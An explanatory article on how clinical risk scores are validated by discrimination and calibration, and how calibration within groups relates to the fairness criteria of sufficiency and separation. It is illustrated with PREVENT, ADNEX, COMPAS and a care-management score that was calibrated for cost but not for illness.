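# Clinical outcome validation and the sufficiency criterion as tests of algorithmic fairness

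## How a clinical risk score is validated

A clinical risk score is a number calculated from facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and test results. It estimates or ranks the patient's chance of an outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years or a tumour that turns out to be malignant. Some scores are regression equations and others are machine-learning models. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and note that very few models reach routine use.

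Researchers validate clinical risk scores by comparing predictions with what later happens to patients, and they have often done this separately for men and women or for racial groups. Machine learning researchers studying fairness later arrived at nearly the same test, which they called sufficiency, alongside a rival criterion, separation, which compares error rates. If a score gives two patients from different groups a 10% risk, validation can show whether about ten in a hundred patients with that score in each group go on to have the outcome. It cannot settle whether meeting that standard makes the score fair.

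### From a risk to a decision

Acting on a risk estimate usually requires a threshold: patients at or above it get the treatment, referral or extra test, and patients below it do not. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold for advanced rather than conservative surgery is 10%. Among women at exactly that risk, surgeons would perform nine unneeded advanced operations for every malignant tumour they treated, so choosing 10% implies that the benefit of the right operation is nine times the harm of an unneeded one. Clinicians in different countries proposed thresholds from 5%, which means accepting 19 unneeded operations per cancer, to 40%, which means accepting three for every two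 cancers. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the 10% threshold flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. It missed 20 cancers among the remaining 316.

This arithmetic holds only if the predicted risks are correct. Suppose patients in one group with a score of 10% actually have a 20% chance of cancer. A surgeon who operates at a score of 10% unknowingly applies a 20% threshold to that group. The surgeon then accepts four unneeded operations per cancer instead of nine, and patients in that group must have twice the intended risk to qualify for surgery.

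### From cohort to comparison

External validation means testing a finished score on patients whose data were not used to build it. Researchers apply the model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, describe five steps: find a suitable dataset, compute each patient's predicted risk, measure how accurate the predictions were, assess clinical usefulness (often by net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives), and report the results following a published guideline.

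Testing on new patients matters because a model nearly always performs better on the data used to build it. Collins and colleagues show this with a model that predicts death in hospital after injury, using data from a trial of 20,207 patients. They measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model built on the whole trial scored 0.815, but models built and tested on the same small samples of it scored from 0.7 to just under 1.

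One example is the validation of PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for cardiovascular risk. In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) started with more than 1.4 million primary care patients of Sutter Health, a health system in Northern California. They began follow-up two years after each patient's first visit and excluded anyone whose records showed cardiovascular disease during those two years. They used readings from the same period as inputs to the equations, then searched diagnoses and death records for a first cardiovascular event over up to ten years. Follow-up averaged 8.1 years, and 22,648 of 361,778 patients had an event. Finally, they compared predicted with observed events, overall and within each racial and ethnic group.

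That final cohort is under half of the 754,584 patients who were the right age and free of disease. Another 339,715 were excluded because their records lacked at least one required measurement, and people with complete records may well differ from people without them.

The observed risk is also an estimate. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, followed 542,848 members of a Californian health plan from September 2009 for up to ten years, but a quarter of them had less than about five years of follow-up. Au and colleagues applied the usual remedy, the Kaplan-Meier method, which estimates how many people would have had the event if everyone had stayed under observation. The method assumes that people who leave have the same risk as those who remain, and it counts a patient who dies of cancer as having left.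 Harris, Bilker and Hennessy (2026), in *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations*, object that this inflates the observed cardiovascular rate, most of all in groups where many people die early of other causes. Part of an apparent gap between groups can therefore come from how researchers count deaths from other causes.

Collins and colleagues dislike calling any model "validated". A model's performance varies with place, period and population, so a good result in one cohort does not show that it will perform well in another. Nor does a good result in one group show that it will perform well in other groups within the same cohort.

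### Discrimination and calibration

Two properties of a score matter most in the comparison, discrimination and calibration, and a score can have either without the other. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. (The term does not refer here to discrimination against people.) The usual measure is the C statistic, also called the AUC or AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. If a score is calibrated, about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome.

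An invented score that sorts patients into three bands makes the difference plain.

| Risk given by the score | Patients in each group | Outcomes in group A | Outcomes in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 80 |

The score is perfectly calibrated in group A, but every predicted risk in group B is half what it should be. The C statistic, counting ties as half, is 0.79 in group A and 0.87 in group B, so a researcher who compared only how well the score ranks patients would conclude that it works better in group B. With a treatment threshold of 15%, the middle hundred patients in group B go untreated although 20% of them have the outcome.

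Real scores can also rank patients well while misestimating their risk. ADNEX had a high AUROC of 0.91 in the 894 women, but 23% more of them had cancer than the model predicted. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, but no woman would then qualify for advanced surgery. In *Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a widely studied lung cancer model reached an AUC of 0.79 overall but underestimated risk among Japanese American, Latino and Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander participants.

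### Levels of calibration

In 2016 Van Calster and other statisticians defined four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last, and clinical researchers now use them widely.

Mean calibration compares the average predicted risk with the overall frequency of the outcome, called the base rate. It is a weak test, because a score that gave every patient the base rate would pass without distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

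Weak calibration adds a check on spread. The researcher fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the predicted risk R, with both sides in log-odds:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit(R), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Fixing b at 1 and estimating a gives the calibration intercept, which is 0 when the predicted risks are right on average and positive when they are too low. Letting b vary gives the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that the risks are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A slope above 1 means that they are too close together. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, so its risks were generally too low but had about the right spread.

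When most people call a score calibrated, they mean moderate calibration. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines this formally as P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r for every value r, in the notation used here. Researchers check it with a calibration curve, plotting observed frequency against predicted risk and looking for departures from the diagonal.

The calibration curve can expose faults that the summary numbers miss. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Observed deaths were 1.01 times predicted deaths, which is almost perfect, but the slope was 0.72. The curve showed good agreement up to a risk of about 15% and clear overestimation above 20%. If they had plotted only ten points, one for each tenth of the patients, nine would have fallen below 20% and the plot would have hidden most of the problem. If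 doctors use a decision threshold of 5% or 10%, errors among patients at 40% change few decisions. In Riley and colleagues' breast cancer example, by contrast, the slope was acceptable at 1.10, but there were 27% more recurrences than predicted.

Strong calibration requires predicted and observed risk to agree for every combination of predictor values, such as age, blood pressure and test result. Van Calster and colleagues consider this practically unachievable. In their 2016 paper, they argued for aiming at moderate calibration instead and proved that decisions based on a moderately calibrated score are on average no worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

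Van Calster and colleagues place calibration within subgroups between moderate and strong calibration, and they plot it for ADNEX by menopausal status. It is stricter than moderate calibration because errors in different groups can cancel in the overall curve. Suppose equal numbers of patients from groups A and B have a score of 10%, and the outcome occurs in 5% of those from A and 15% of those from B. The overall frequency is then 10%, so the overall curve lies on the diagonal at that score. In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) cite a real example, the Framingham Offspring score for type 2 diabetes, which overestimated risk for non-Hispanic White people and underestimated it for non-Hispanic Black people. A score that is calibrated in every group is also calibrated overall, because the overall frequency at each score is a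 weighted average of the group frequencies.

Although it ranks below strong calibration, the subgroup plot can reveal an error that strong calibration permits when the group characteristic is not in the model. Strong calibration concerns only the predictors in the model, and many scores leave out race. Such a score could be right for every combination of its predictors and still underestimate risk for Black patients, if their risk is higher than that of White patients with identical entries.

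### Reading published ratios and slopes

Papers define these quantities differently under the same names, sometimes in opposite ways. Here, mean calibration is always average predicted risk divided by observed risk, so a value below 1 means the score underestimates risk. Au and colleagues compute it the same way. Van Calster and colleagues divide observed by expected risk, which gives 1.23 for ADNEX instead of 0.81. Riley and colleagues accept either ratio.

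The direction of the calibration ratio can change even within a paper. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, tested three heart-risk scores on 79,497 adults in China. Their methods define mean calibration as predicted over observed, but their figures are observed over predicted. They give 0.651 for one score in men and describe it as a 34.9% overestimate. As predicted over observed, that would be 1.54. Their 1.294 for PREVENT in men, an underestimate, would be 0.77. Papers also differ on how to read the calibration intercept. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* treats a value above 0 as overestimation, whereas Van Calster and colleagues read it as underestimation.

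The slope causes the most trouble, because researchers compute it in different ways. Yan and colleagues sorted patients into tenths by predicted risk and fitted a straight line to the observed risks. A slope above 1 then means that the score underpredicts risk, whereas a logistic slope above 1 means that its predictions are not spread out enough. Li and colleagues used the slope from a Cox model, a regression for the time until an event. In group B of the invented score, the straight line has a slope of exactly 2 and the logistic slope is about 1.4. If every patient's odds had been double the prediction, the logistic slope would have been exactly 1 and would not have revealed the error. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, reviewed papers from 2016 and 2017 and found that 17 of 33 used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

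A calibration slope therefore means little without its definition. Mathew, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score*, describe a slope of 0.51 for PREVENT's predecessor among US veterans as overprediction, which agrees with Yan and colleagues' usage. If 0.51 were a logistic slope, it would mean that the highest predicted risks were too high and the lowest too low, and it would not determine the average error.

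Recalibration adjusts a score's outputs to match observed frequencies. It shifts all the risks up or down, and sometimes also changes their spread, either for everyone together or for each group separately. A single adjustment for everyone keeps patients in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination. When Li and colleagues recalibrated PREVENT for men, the calibration slope went from 0.83 to 1.03 in held-out patients, while the C statistic stayed at 0.69.

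## How calibration in each group corresponds to sufficiency

Fairness researchers in machine learning describe a score using three variables, the score itself (R), the outcome (Y) and the group (A). They have proposed dozens of fairness criteria. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) reduce these to three in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. Each requires two of the variables to be statistically independent (⊥), meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other.

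| Criterion | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | R ⊥ A | Scores have the same distribution in every group. |
| Separation | R ⊥ A given Y | Among patients with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group. |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ A given R | Among patients with the same score, the outcome is equally frequent in every group. |

Suppose a heart-risk score is used for people in their forties and seventies. Independence would require the same share of each age group to score above 10%, even though heart attacks are much more common in the older group. Separation would require scores to have the same distribution in both age groups among people who go on to have a heart attack, and also among those who do not. Sufficiency would require only that people who score 10% have the same risk at 45 as at 75.

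The criteria also apply to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe a statin. Separation then means that the groups have equal sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom the rule flags) and equal false positive rates (the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags). Sufficiency means that the share of flagged patients who have the outcome is the same in every group, and that the share of unflagged patients who have it is also the same in every group. The first of these shares is the positive predictive value, and its equality across groups is called predictive parity.

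Sufficiency groups patients by a score that the doctor can see, whereas separation groups them by an outcome that nobody knows when the decision is made. *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022) therefore links sufficiency with the decision-maker's point of view and separation with that of the people affected. This division fits bank lending, the paper's main example, better than medicine, where patients also rely on what their scores mean.

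### One relabelling apart

Calibration by group requires, for every score r and every group a,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r.

Sufficiency requires, for every score r and any two groups a and b,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b).

A score that is calibrated in each group also satisfies sufficiency, because the outcome rate among people with score r is then r in every group. However, a score can satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated. Many clinical scores are point totals, which cannot be calibrated because they are not probabilities. They can still satisfy sufficiency if each total corresponds to the same risk in every group, for example if 7 points corresponds to a 12% risk in both men and women.

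Barocas and colleagues prove that a single relabelling can make a score that satisfies sufficiency calibrated in every group. Let ℓ(r) be the risk at score r, which is the same in every group under sufficiency, and replace each score r with ℓ(r). In any one group, the patients whose new score is s may have had different old scores, but each of those old scores corresponded to a risk of s in that group, so together these patients have a risk of s. The new score is therefore calibrated in every group.

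In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) worked with COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10 and which US courts use to predict reoffending. They replaced each score with the share of all defendants at that score who reoffended, ignoring race. The resulting scores are calibrated within each racial group only to the extent that COMPAS already satisfied sufficiency, and they accept that it approximately did.

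The relabelling must be the same for everyone. If 7 points means a 12% risk in men and a 6% risk in women, no single label is right for both. Researchers could recalibrate by group, giving men and women separate labels, but a doctor would then need to know the patient's sex to interpret 7 points.

The clinical test therefore adds one requirement to the fairness test. A score is calibrated in every group if and only if it is sufficient and also calibrated overall. If patients who score 10% have the same risk in every group, and their risk is 10% when the groups are combined, then it must be 10% in each group.

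A score can satisfy sufficiency and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose that in both group A and group B, patients with scores of 5%, 10% and 20% have actual risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. The score is sufficient because, once it is known, group membership adds no information about risk. But it would fail any clinical validation because it predicts half the actual risk in both groups (a mean calibration of 0.5), and patients in both would miss treatment they should have had.

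A score can be calibrated by group and sufficient without being useful. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) point out in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that a score meets both criteria if it gives every person the average risk of their group. If the groups were men and women, all men would get one number and all women another, so the score could not help a doctor choose among patients of the same sex.

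### Which validation measures test sufficiency

*Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a small example of a score that is calibrated overall but not within either sex. The example has 50 men and 50 women, and the score takes only two values.

| Score | Patients | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 men | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 40 women | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 40 men | 0.1 |
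| 0.2 | 10 women | 0.6 |

Of the 50 patients with a score of 0.8, 4 men and 36 women are expected to have the outcome, which is 80%. Of the 50 with a score of 0.2, 4 men and 6 women are expected to have it, which is 20%. So the score is perfectly calibrated overall.

With a treatment threshold of 0.5, doctors treat everyone who scores 0.8, including ten men whose risk is only 0.4 and who should not be treated. They do not treat anyone who scores 0.2, including ten women whose risk is 0.6 and who should be treated. At this threshold the harm of a false positive equals the benefit of a true positive, so net benefit is true positives minus false positives, divided by the number of patients. For the whole population it is 0.30, compared with zero for treating everyone or no one. Among men, however, it is −0.04, so treating no men would be better. Among women it is 0.64, and treating all of them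 would raise it to 0.68. A doctor who ignored the score and treated all the women and none of the men would achieve a net benefit of 0.34 overall, more than the 0.30 achieved by using the score.

The same hundred patients can serve to check which of the usual validation measures would reveal the problem.

| Measure | Men | Women | Does comparing the groups test sufficiency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration curve: risk at a score of 0.8 | 40% | 90% | Yes |
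| Calibration curve: risk at a score of 0.2 | 10% | 60% | Yes |
| Mean calibration | 2.00 | 0.81 | In part |
| Logistic calibration slope | 0.65 | 0.65 | In part |
| C statistic | 0.68 | 0.68 | No |
| Positive predictive value at a threshold of 0.5 | 40% | 90% | For the decision, not the score |

Comparing the groups' calibration curves tests sufficiency directly. A score is sufficient if the curves coincide, even if they lie off the diagonal, and calibrated by group if they coincide on the diagonal. Grouping scores into bands can make a sufficient score appear to fail this test. In a band from 10% to 20%, one group's scores may average 12% and another's 18%, so their observed risks will differ even if every score is correct. Researchers can avoid this by plotting each group's observed risk in a band against that group's own average score.

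Mean calibration reveals the failure here, but it can also miss a failure or suggest one that doesn't exist. Errors at high and low scores can cancel within each group, leaving a ratio of 1 in both groups although their curves differ. The ratios can also differ when the score is sufficient. Suppose that, in both groups, 5% of patients with a score of 5% have the outcome, but 40% of those with a score of 20% do. If 90% of group A has the lower score and 90% of group B has the higher one, mean calibration is 0.76 in A and 0.51 in B. Neither group is at a disadvantage at any given score, but the ratios differ because a larger share of group B has the score that is wrong. A difference in mean calibration is proof that sufficiency fails only if the score is calibrated overall, as Hoessly's is.

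The calibration slope does not detect the failure. Moving from the lower score to the higher one multiplies the odds of the outcome by six in both men and women, so the slopes are identical, although at either score the women's odds are 13.5 times the men's. A researcher who also compared the intercepts would find the difference. If the log-odds of the outcome are linear in the score, having equal slopes and equal intercepts is equivalent to sufficiency. If the relation is curved, two groups with different mixes of scores can yield different fitted lines even though they share the same curve.

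Comparing C statistics between groups does not test sufficiency, because they can be very unequal when sufficiency holds and are equal in Hoessly's example, where it fails badly. Suppose two groups each have half their patients at one score and half at another, and every score matches the patients' actual risk. If the scores are 0.1 and 0.9 in one group and 0.4 and 0.6 in the other, the C statistics are 0.90 and 0.60. The first group's patients are easier to rank because their risks differ more. Castelnovo and colleagues group equality of C statistics with equality of accuracy, a criterion separate from sufficiency. A low C statistic in one group can be a problem because the score helps doctors less there, but this is a different problem from the same score corresponding to different risks in different groups.

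### What happens at a threshold

Positive predictive value needs separate treatment, because a decision can fail the test that the score behind it passes. Suppose that doctors flag everyone with a risk of at least 50%, that the only scores above this threshold are 0.6 and 0.9, and that both are correct in both groups. In group A, 80% of flagged patients have a score of 0.6 and 20% have a score of 0.9. In group B the proportions are reversed. The positive predictive values are

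group A: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

group B: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84.

The score is calibrated by group and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet predictive parity fails. A predictive value is an average over all flagged patients, and more of group B's flagged patients score far above the threshold. Comparing predictive values therefore cannot show whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group.

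Doctors could restore parity only by treating patients with equal risks differently. Of every 100 flagged patients in group A, 80 have a score of 0.6. To raise the group's predictive value to 0.84, doctors would have to stop flagging and treating 75 of those 80, while still treating every patient in group B with the same risk.

Benger and Ligett show that a decision based on a score can violate sufficiency even when the score satisfies it, and even when the scores are the true risks. Independence and separation don't have this problem. If a score satisfies either one, any decision that depends only on the score does too, and the same threshold can be used for every group. Earlier researchers had proposed letting the algorithm decline to decide some cases, or had assumed that scores vary continuously. Benger and Ligett solve the problem exactly for scores that take a limited number of values,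 and they require equal outcome rates across groups among unflagged people as well as flagged ones.

Their method begins by working out, for each group separately, which pairs of rates are possible. The first rate is the positive predictive value (PPV) and the second is the false omission rate (FOR), the share of unflagged people who have the outcome. If a rule flags a proportion μ of a group, the group's base rate fixes the relation between the two:

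base rate = μ × PPV + (1 − μ) × FOR.

For any given μ, flagging people in order of their scores gives the highest predictive value and the lowest false omission rate, though getting the number right may require a random draw among those at the last score. Mixing that rule with random selection gives every less accurate pair of these two values. Benger and Ligett look for pairs that are possible in all groups and choose the one that makes the fewest errors, or the least serious ones. This pair is usually the most accurate one possible in one group but less accurate than the scores allow in the other. In the second group a threshold would be too accurate, so the rule has to make some selections at random.

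Benger and Ligett tried the method on FICO credit scores, predicting which Black and White borrowers would repay. The most accurate rule without a fairness requirement was right 88.2% of the time, with predictive values of 0.91 for White borrowers and 0.79 for Black borrowers, and false omission rates of 0.20 and 0.13. The fair rule was right 86.8% of the time, with a predictive value of 0.91 and a false omission rate of 0.23 in both groups. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points, but the base-rate relation above implies that the share of Black borrowers classed as likely to repay fell by about 15 percentage points. In a test on census data, where the researchers had to estimate the calibrated scores themselves, the remaining gaps between men and women were under half a percentage point, and accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7%. With more groups, they add, there may be no pair of rates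 that every group can reach.

A hospital that adopted such a rule would sometimes have to select a lower-risk patient over a higher-risk one in the same group. Checking the calibration curve near the threshold avoids this, because it shows whether patients who only just meet the threshold have the same risk in every group.

That check is rarely possible when people decide without a score. Researchers who audit human decisions often compare how the chosen cases turned out, and Castelnovo and colleagues give "outcome test" as another name for predictive parity. Suppose doctors decide by judgement whom to send for a scan, and the scans find disease in 66% of patients from group A and 84% of patients from group B. The example above gives exactly these figures for doctors who hold everyone to the same threshold, so an auditor who inferred that the doctors demand stronger signs of disease before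 scanning patients from group B could be wrong.

The outcome test can also miss a real difference in treatment. If the doctors began to scan group B patients with a 40% risk, and these patients made up 41% of that group's scans, the scans would find disease in 66% of scanned patients in both groups. An auditor would see equal rates even though the doctors were using a different threshold for each group. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. Averages depend on patients far from the threshold, but the question is about those near it. Error rates are also averages, and Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, accept infra-marginality as an argument against requiring equal error rates.

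### Why sufficiency conflicts with separation

If two groups have different base rates, no realistic score can satisfy both sufficiency and separation. The proof for a yes-or-no decision needs only the formula for positive predictive value. Write p for the group's base rate, TPR for sensitivity and FPR for the false positive rate:

PPV = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, so it satisfies separation. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 10%, it flags 80 of the 100 who have the disease and 180 of the 900 who do not, so its positive predictive value is 80 out of 260, or about 0.31. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30%, it flags 240 of the 300 who have the disease and 140 of the 700 who do not, so its positive predictive value is 240 out of 380, or about 0.63, which is about twice the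 value in the first group.

Rearranging the formula shows that this happens with any numbers:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p).

Separation makes TPR / FPR the same in both groups, so the odds of disease after a positive result must differ between the groups by the same factor as the odds before it, here 3.9. Leaving aside a test that detects no cases, a test can satisfy both separation and sufficiency only if the base rates are equal or the test is perfect. A false positive rate of zero makes the positive predictive value 1 in both groups, but sufficiency also requires unflagged patients to have the same risk of disease in both groups. When base rates differ, that happens only if the sensitivity is 1.

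The same reasoning extends to a score with many values. At any score r, the odds of the outcome in a group are its base-rate odds multiplied by P(R = r | Y = 1) / P(R = r | Y = 0). Separation makes that ratio equal in all groups, so the groups' odds at every score differ by the same factor as their base-rate odds. With base rates of 10% and 30%, if patients in the first group with a given score have a 10% risk, patients in the second group with that score have a 30% risk. Barocas and colleagues state more generally that separation and sufficiency cannot both hold when the base rates differ and every score leaves some uncertainty about the outcome in every group.

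Independence conflicts with sufficiency for a simpler reason. A group's base rate is the average, over its patients, of the risk at each score. If each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, and the scores have the same distribution in both, the base rates must be equal. For a yes-or-no outcome, independence also conflicts with separation unless the base rates are equal or the score is unrelated to the outcome. A group's score distribution is a mixture of the distributions for patients with and without the outcome. Separation makes those two distributions the same in every group, so if they differ from each other, the mixtures can match only if every group has the same proportion of patients with the outcome.

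The conflict between sufficiency and separation can disappear when the outcome has more than two values. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), Benger and Ligett construct a case with eight possible outcomes, each a different combination of three yes-or-no findings. The findings are more often positive in one group than in the other. A score that counts the positive findings satisfies both criteria, even though the groups differ and the score does not fully determine the outcome, because the count contains all the information the outcome gives about group membership. Clinical outcomes are usually yes or no, so this exception seldom helps.

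In the same paper, Benger and Ligett measure how far a score departs from each criterion, not just whether it passes. If the patient data contain everything about group membership that bears on the outcome, the best available combinations form a smooth curve. A small departure from sufficiency can then bring a comparatively large gain in separation. Decision-makers can also keep a calibrated score and equalise the error rates of the decisions, because the proof applies only when both criteria concern the same score or the same decision. Doing so generally requires different thresholds for different groups.

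### From exam scores to risk scores

Educational researchers had a version of sufficiency half a century before machine learning researchers did. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) examined whether the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, predicted college grades equally well for Black and White students at three integrated colleges. Cleary called a test biased against or in favour of a subgroup if it produced "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for that subgroup. She found no significant difference at the two eastern colleges. Her article on the study in the *Journal of Educational Measurement* (Cleary, 1968) became the usual reference for the definition.

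In practice, Cleary fitted a straight line predicting grades from test scores. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) explain in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that the test is biased if the line for all students together predicts grades that are consistently too high or too low for one group. They add that "biased" suggests unfairness particularly when the predictions are too low. Clinical researchers do nearly the same thing for a yes-or-no outcome when they compare calibration intercepts and slopes by group. Barocas and colleagues say that Cleary's condition follows from sufficiency. This is strictly true if the relation between score and outcome is a straight line.

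In 1971 Einhorn and Bass proposed another criterion, equal predictive values, for employment tests. The same year, Darlington expressed four criteria as correlations, including independence and weaker forms of sufficiency and separation. He also argued visually that the four are incompatible except in degenerate cases. Computer scientists later rediscovered this work.

The formal version dates from 2016, when Van Calster and other statisticians defined their four levels of calibration. That year, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did White defendants, which is a failure of separation. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores were calibrated by race. Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, then proved versions of the conflict described above, so both sides'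 figures could be correct. Also in 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced separation as "equalised odds".

Researchers still use these terms inconsistently. Chouldechova used "calibration" for what Barocas and colleagues call sufficiency, and some authors apply "predictive parity" only to flagged people, while others include unflagged people. Clinical researchers who call a score calibrated across groups normally mean that its predicted risks are correct in each group, while fairness researchers may mean only that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group.

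### Why ordinary training tends towards sufficiency

Developers rarely need to impose sufficiency on a model, because training for accuracy tends to produce it. The best possible score for a patient is the true risk given everything known about them, including group membership, and this score is calibrated in every group. Liu and colleagues prove that a model nearly as accurate as this score must also nearly satisfy sufficiency.

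They measure two gaps. The sufficiency gap is the average difference between the risk of all people at a given score and the risk of people in one's own group at that score. The calibration gap is the average difference between the score and the risk in one's own group. Their theorem limits both:

larger gap ≤ 4 × √((L − L*) / κ).

L is the model's average prediction error and L* is the error of the ideal score. The constant κ depends on how the developers measure error, and is 1 for squared error. If a model's average squared error is 0.0001 above the ideal, neither gap can exceed 0.04, or four percentage points. If the error is 0.01 above the ideal, the limit is 0.4, which rules out very little. For a single group the limit is 2 × √((L − L*) / (κ × the group's share of the population)), so it is higher for smaller groups. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, an excess error of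 0.0001 allows gaps of up to nine percentage points.

The theorem depends on a score being close to the ideal score, and many clinical scores may not be. The ideal score uses group membership, so a model that leaves it out can come close only if group can be inferred from the other data, or if group makes no difference to risk once the other data are known. For squared loss, Liu and colleagues divide the error beyond that of the ideal score into three parts: error from too little training data, error from too simple a model, and error from differences in risk between groups among people whose recorded data are identical. More training data and a better model reduce the first two parts but not the third.

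Benger and Ligett (2025) prove that sufficiency can be impossible in this situation. If the patient data carry less information about group membership than the outcome does, no score that uses only those data is sufficient. In the extreme case, where the data carry no information about the group, every score has the same distribution in each group. This property, called independence, rules out sufficiency whenever base rates differ. Deleting race from the inputs can therefore make the same score correspond to different outcome rates in different racial groups.

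Experiments support both the tendency and its limits. Liu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. With race and gender among the inputs, the score was close to calibrated by race and by gender. Without them, calibration was only slightly worse, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the scores. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of equality, particularly for small groups, whose intervals are wide. As the researchers added training data, however, the sufficiency gap for race shrank towards zero while the separation gap did not. When they removed inputs, the sufficiency gap grew. Barocas and colleagues also found close calibration by race and by sex when they trained a random forest model on census data from California, Texas and Florida.

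The census records had 14 features, several of which help reveal race or gender. A clinical score that uses age, blood pressure and a few laboratory results resembles the experiments with fewer inputs, so its developers cannot assume that it satisfies sufficiency and have to check the calibration curve in each group. Some researchers go further and train models for multicalibration, which means calibration in many overlapping groups at once.

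Barocas and colleagues see it as a drawback that sufficiency arises so easily, because a regulator who required it would often change little about how developers already work. Training also tends to produce sufficiency only for the outcome in the training data. A model trained to predict the cost of care should approach sufficiency for cost, and one widely used care-management score was calibrated across racial groups for cost but not for illness.

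## A care-management score that was calibrated for cost and not for illness

Care-management programmes give patients with complex health problems extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so US health systems use commercial risk scores to decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such scores are applied to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used score, along with its inputs, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later medical records. Outsiders can rarely get all of this for a commercial product. The paper does not name the product, but Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, and Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, identified the company as Optum.

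The study covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White with no other race or ethnicity. Counting each patient once for every calendar year of data gave 11,929 Black and 88,080 White patient-years. For its care-management programme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received information about them and considered whether to enrol them.

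The algorithm used insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year.

### One score, two outcomes

Obermeyer and colleagues define the absence of bias as

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B],

where E means the average, and W and B stand for White and Black patients. This is sufficiency in expectation, or on average. For a yes-or-no outcome it is identical to sufficiency, but for costs it is weaker, because equal averages can hide different distributions. Ten patients who cost $5,000 each have the same average as one who costs $50,000 and nine who cost nothing.

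The researchers applied this definition to two outcomes, cost and illness.

| Outcome | Patients compared | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | At the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Annual cost | In the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | At the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score comes close to meeting the sufficiency criterion for cost, with gaps of 3% and 4% between Black and White patients at equal scores. It clearly fails for illness, because Black patients at the 97th percentile had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage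 points higher. The researchers calculated from earlier trials and long-term studies that these differences correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

Automatic identification began at the 97th percentile, so this comparison avoids the problem of averaging over everyone flagged. The hospital used the same score threshold for all patients, but Black patients had to be sicker to reach it.

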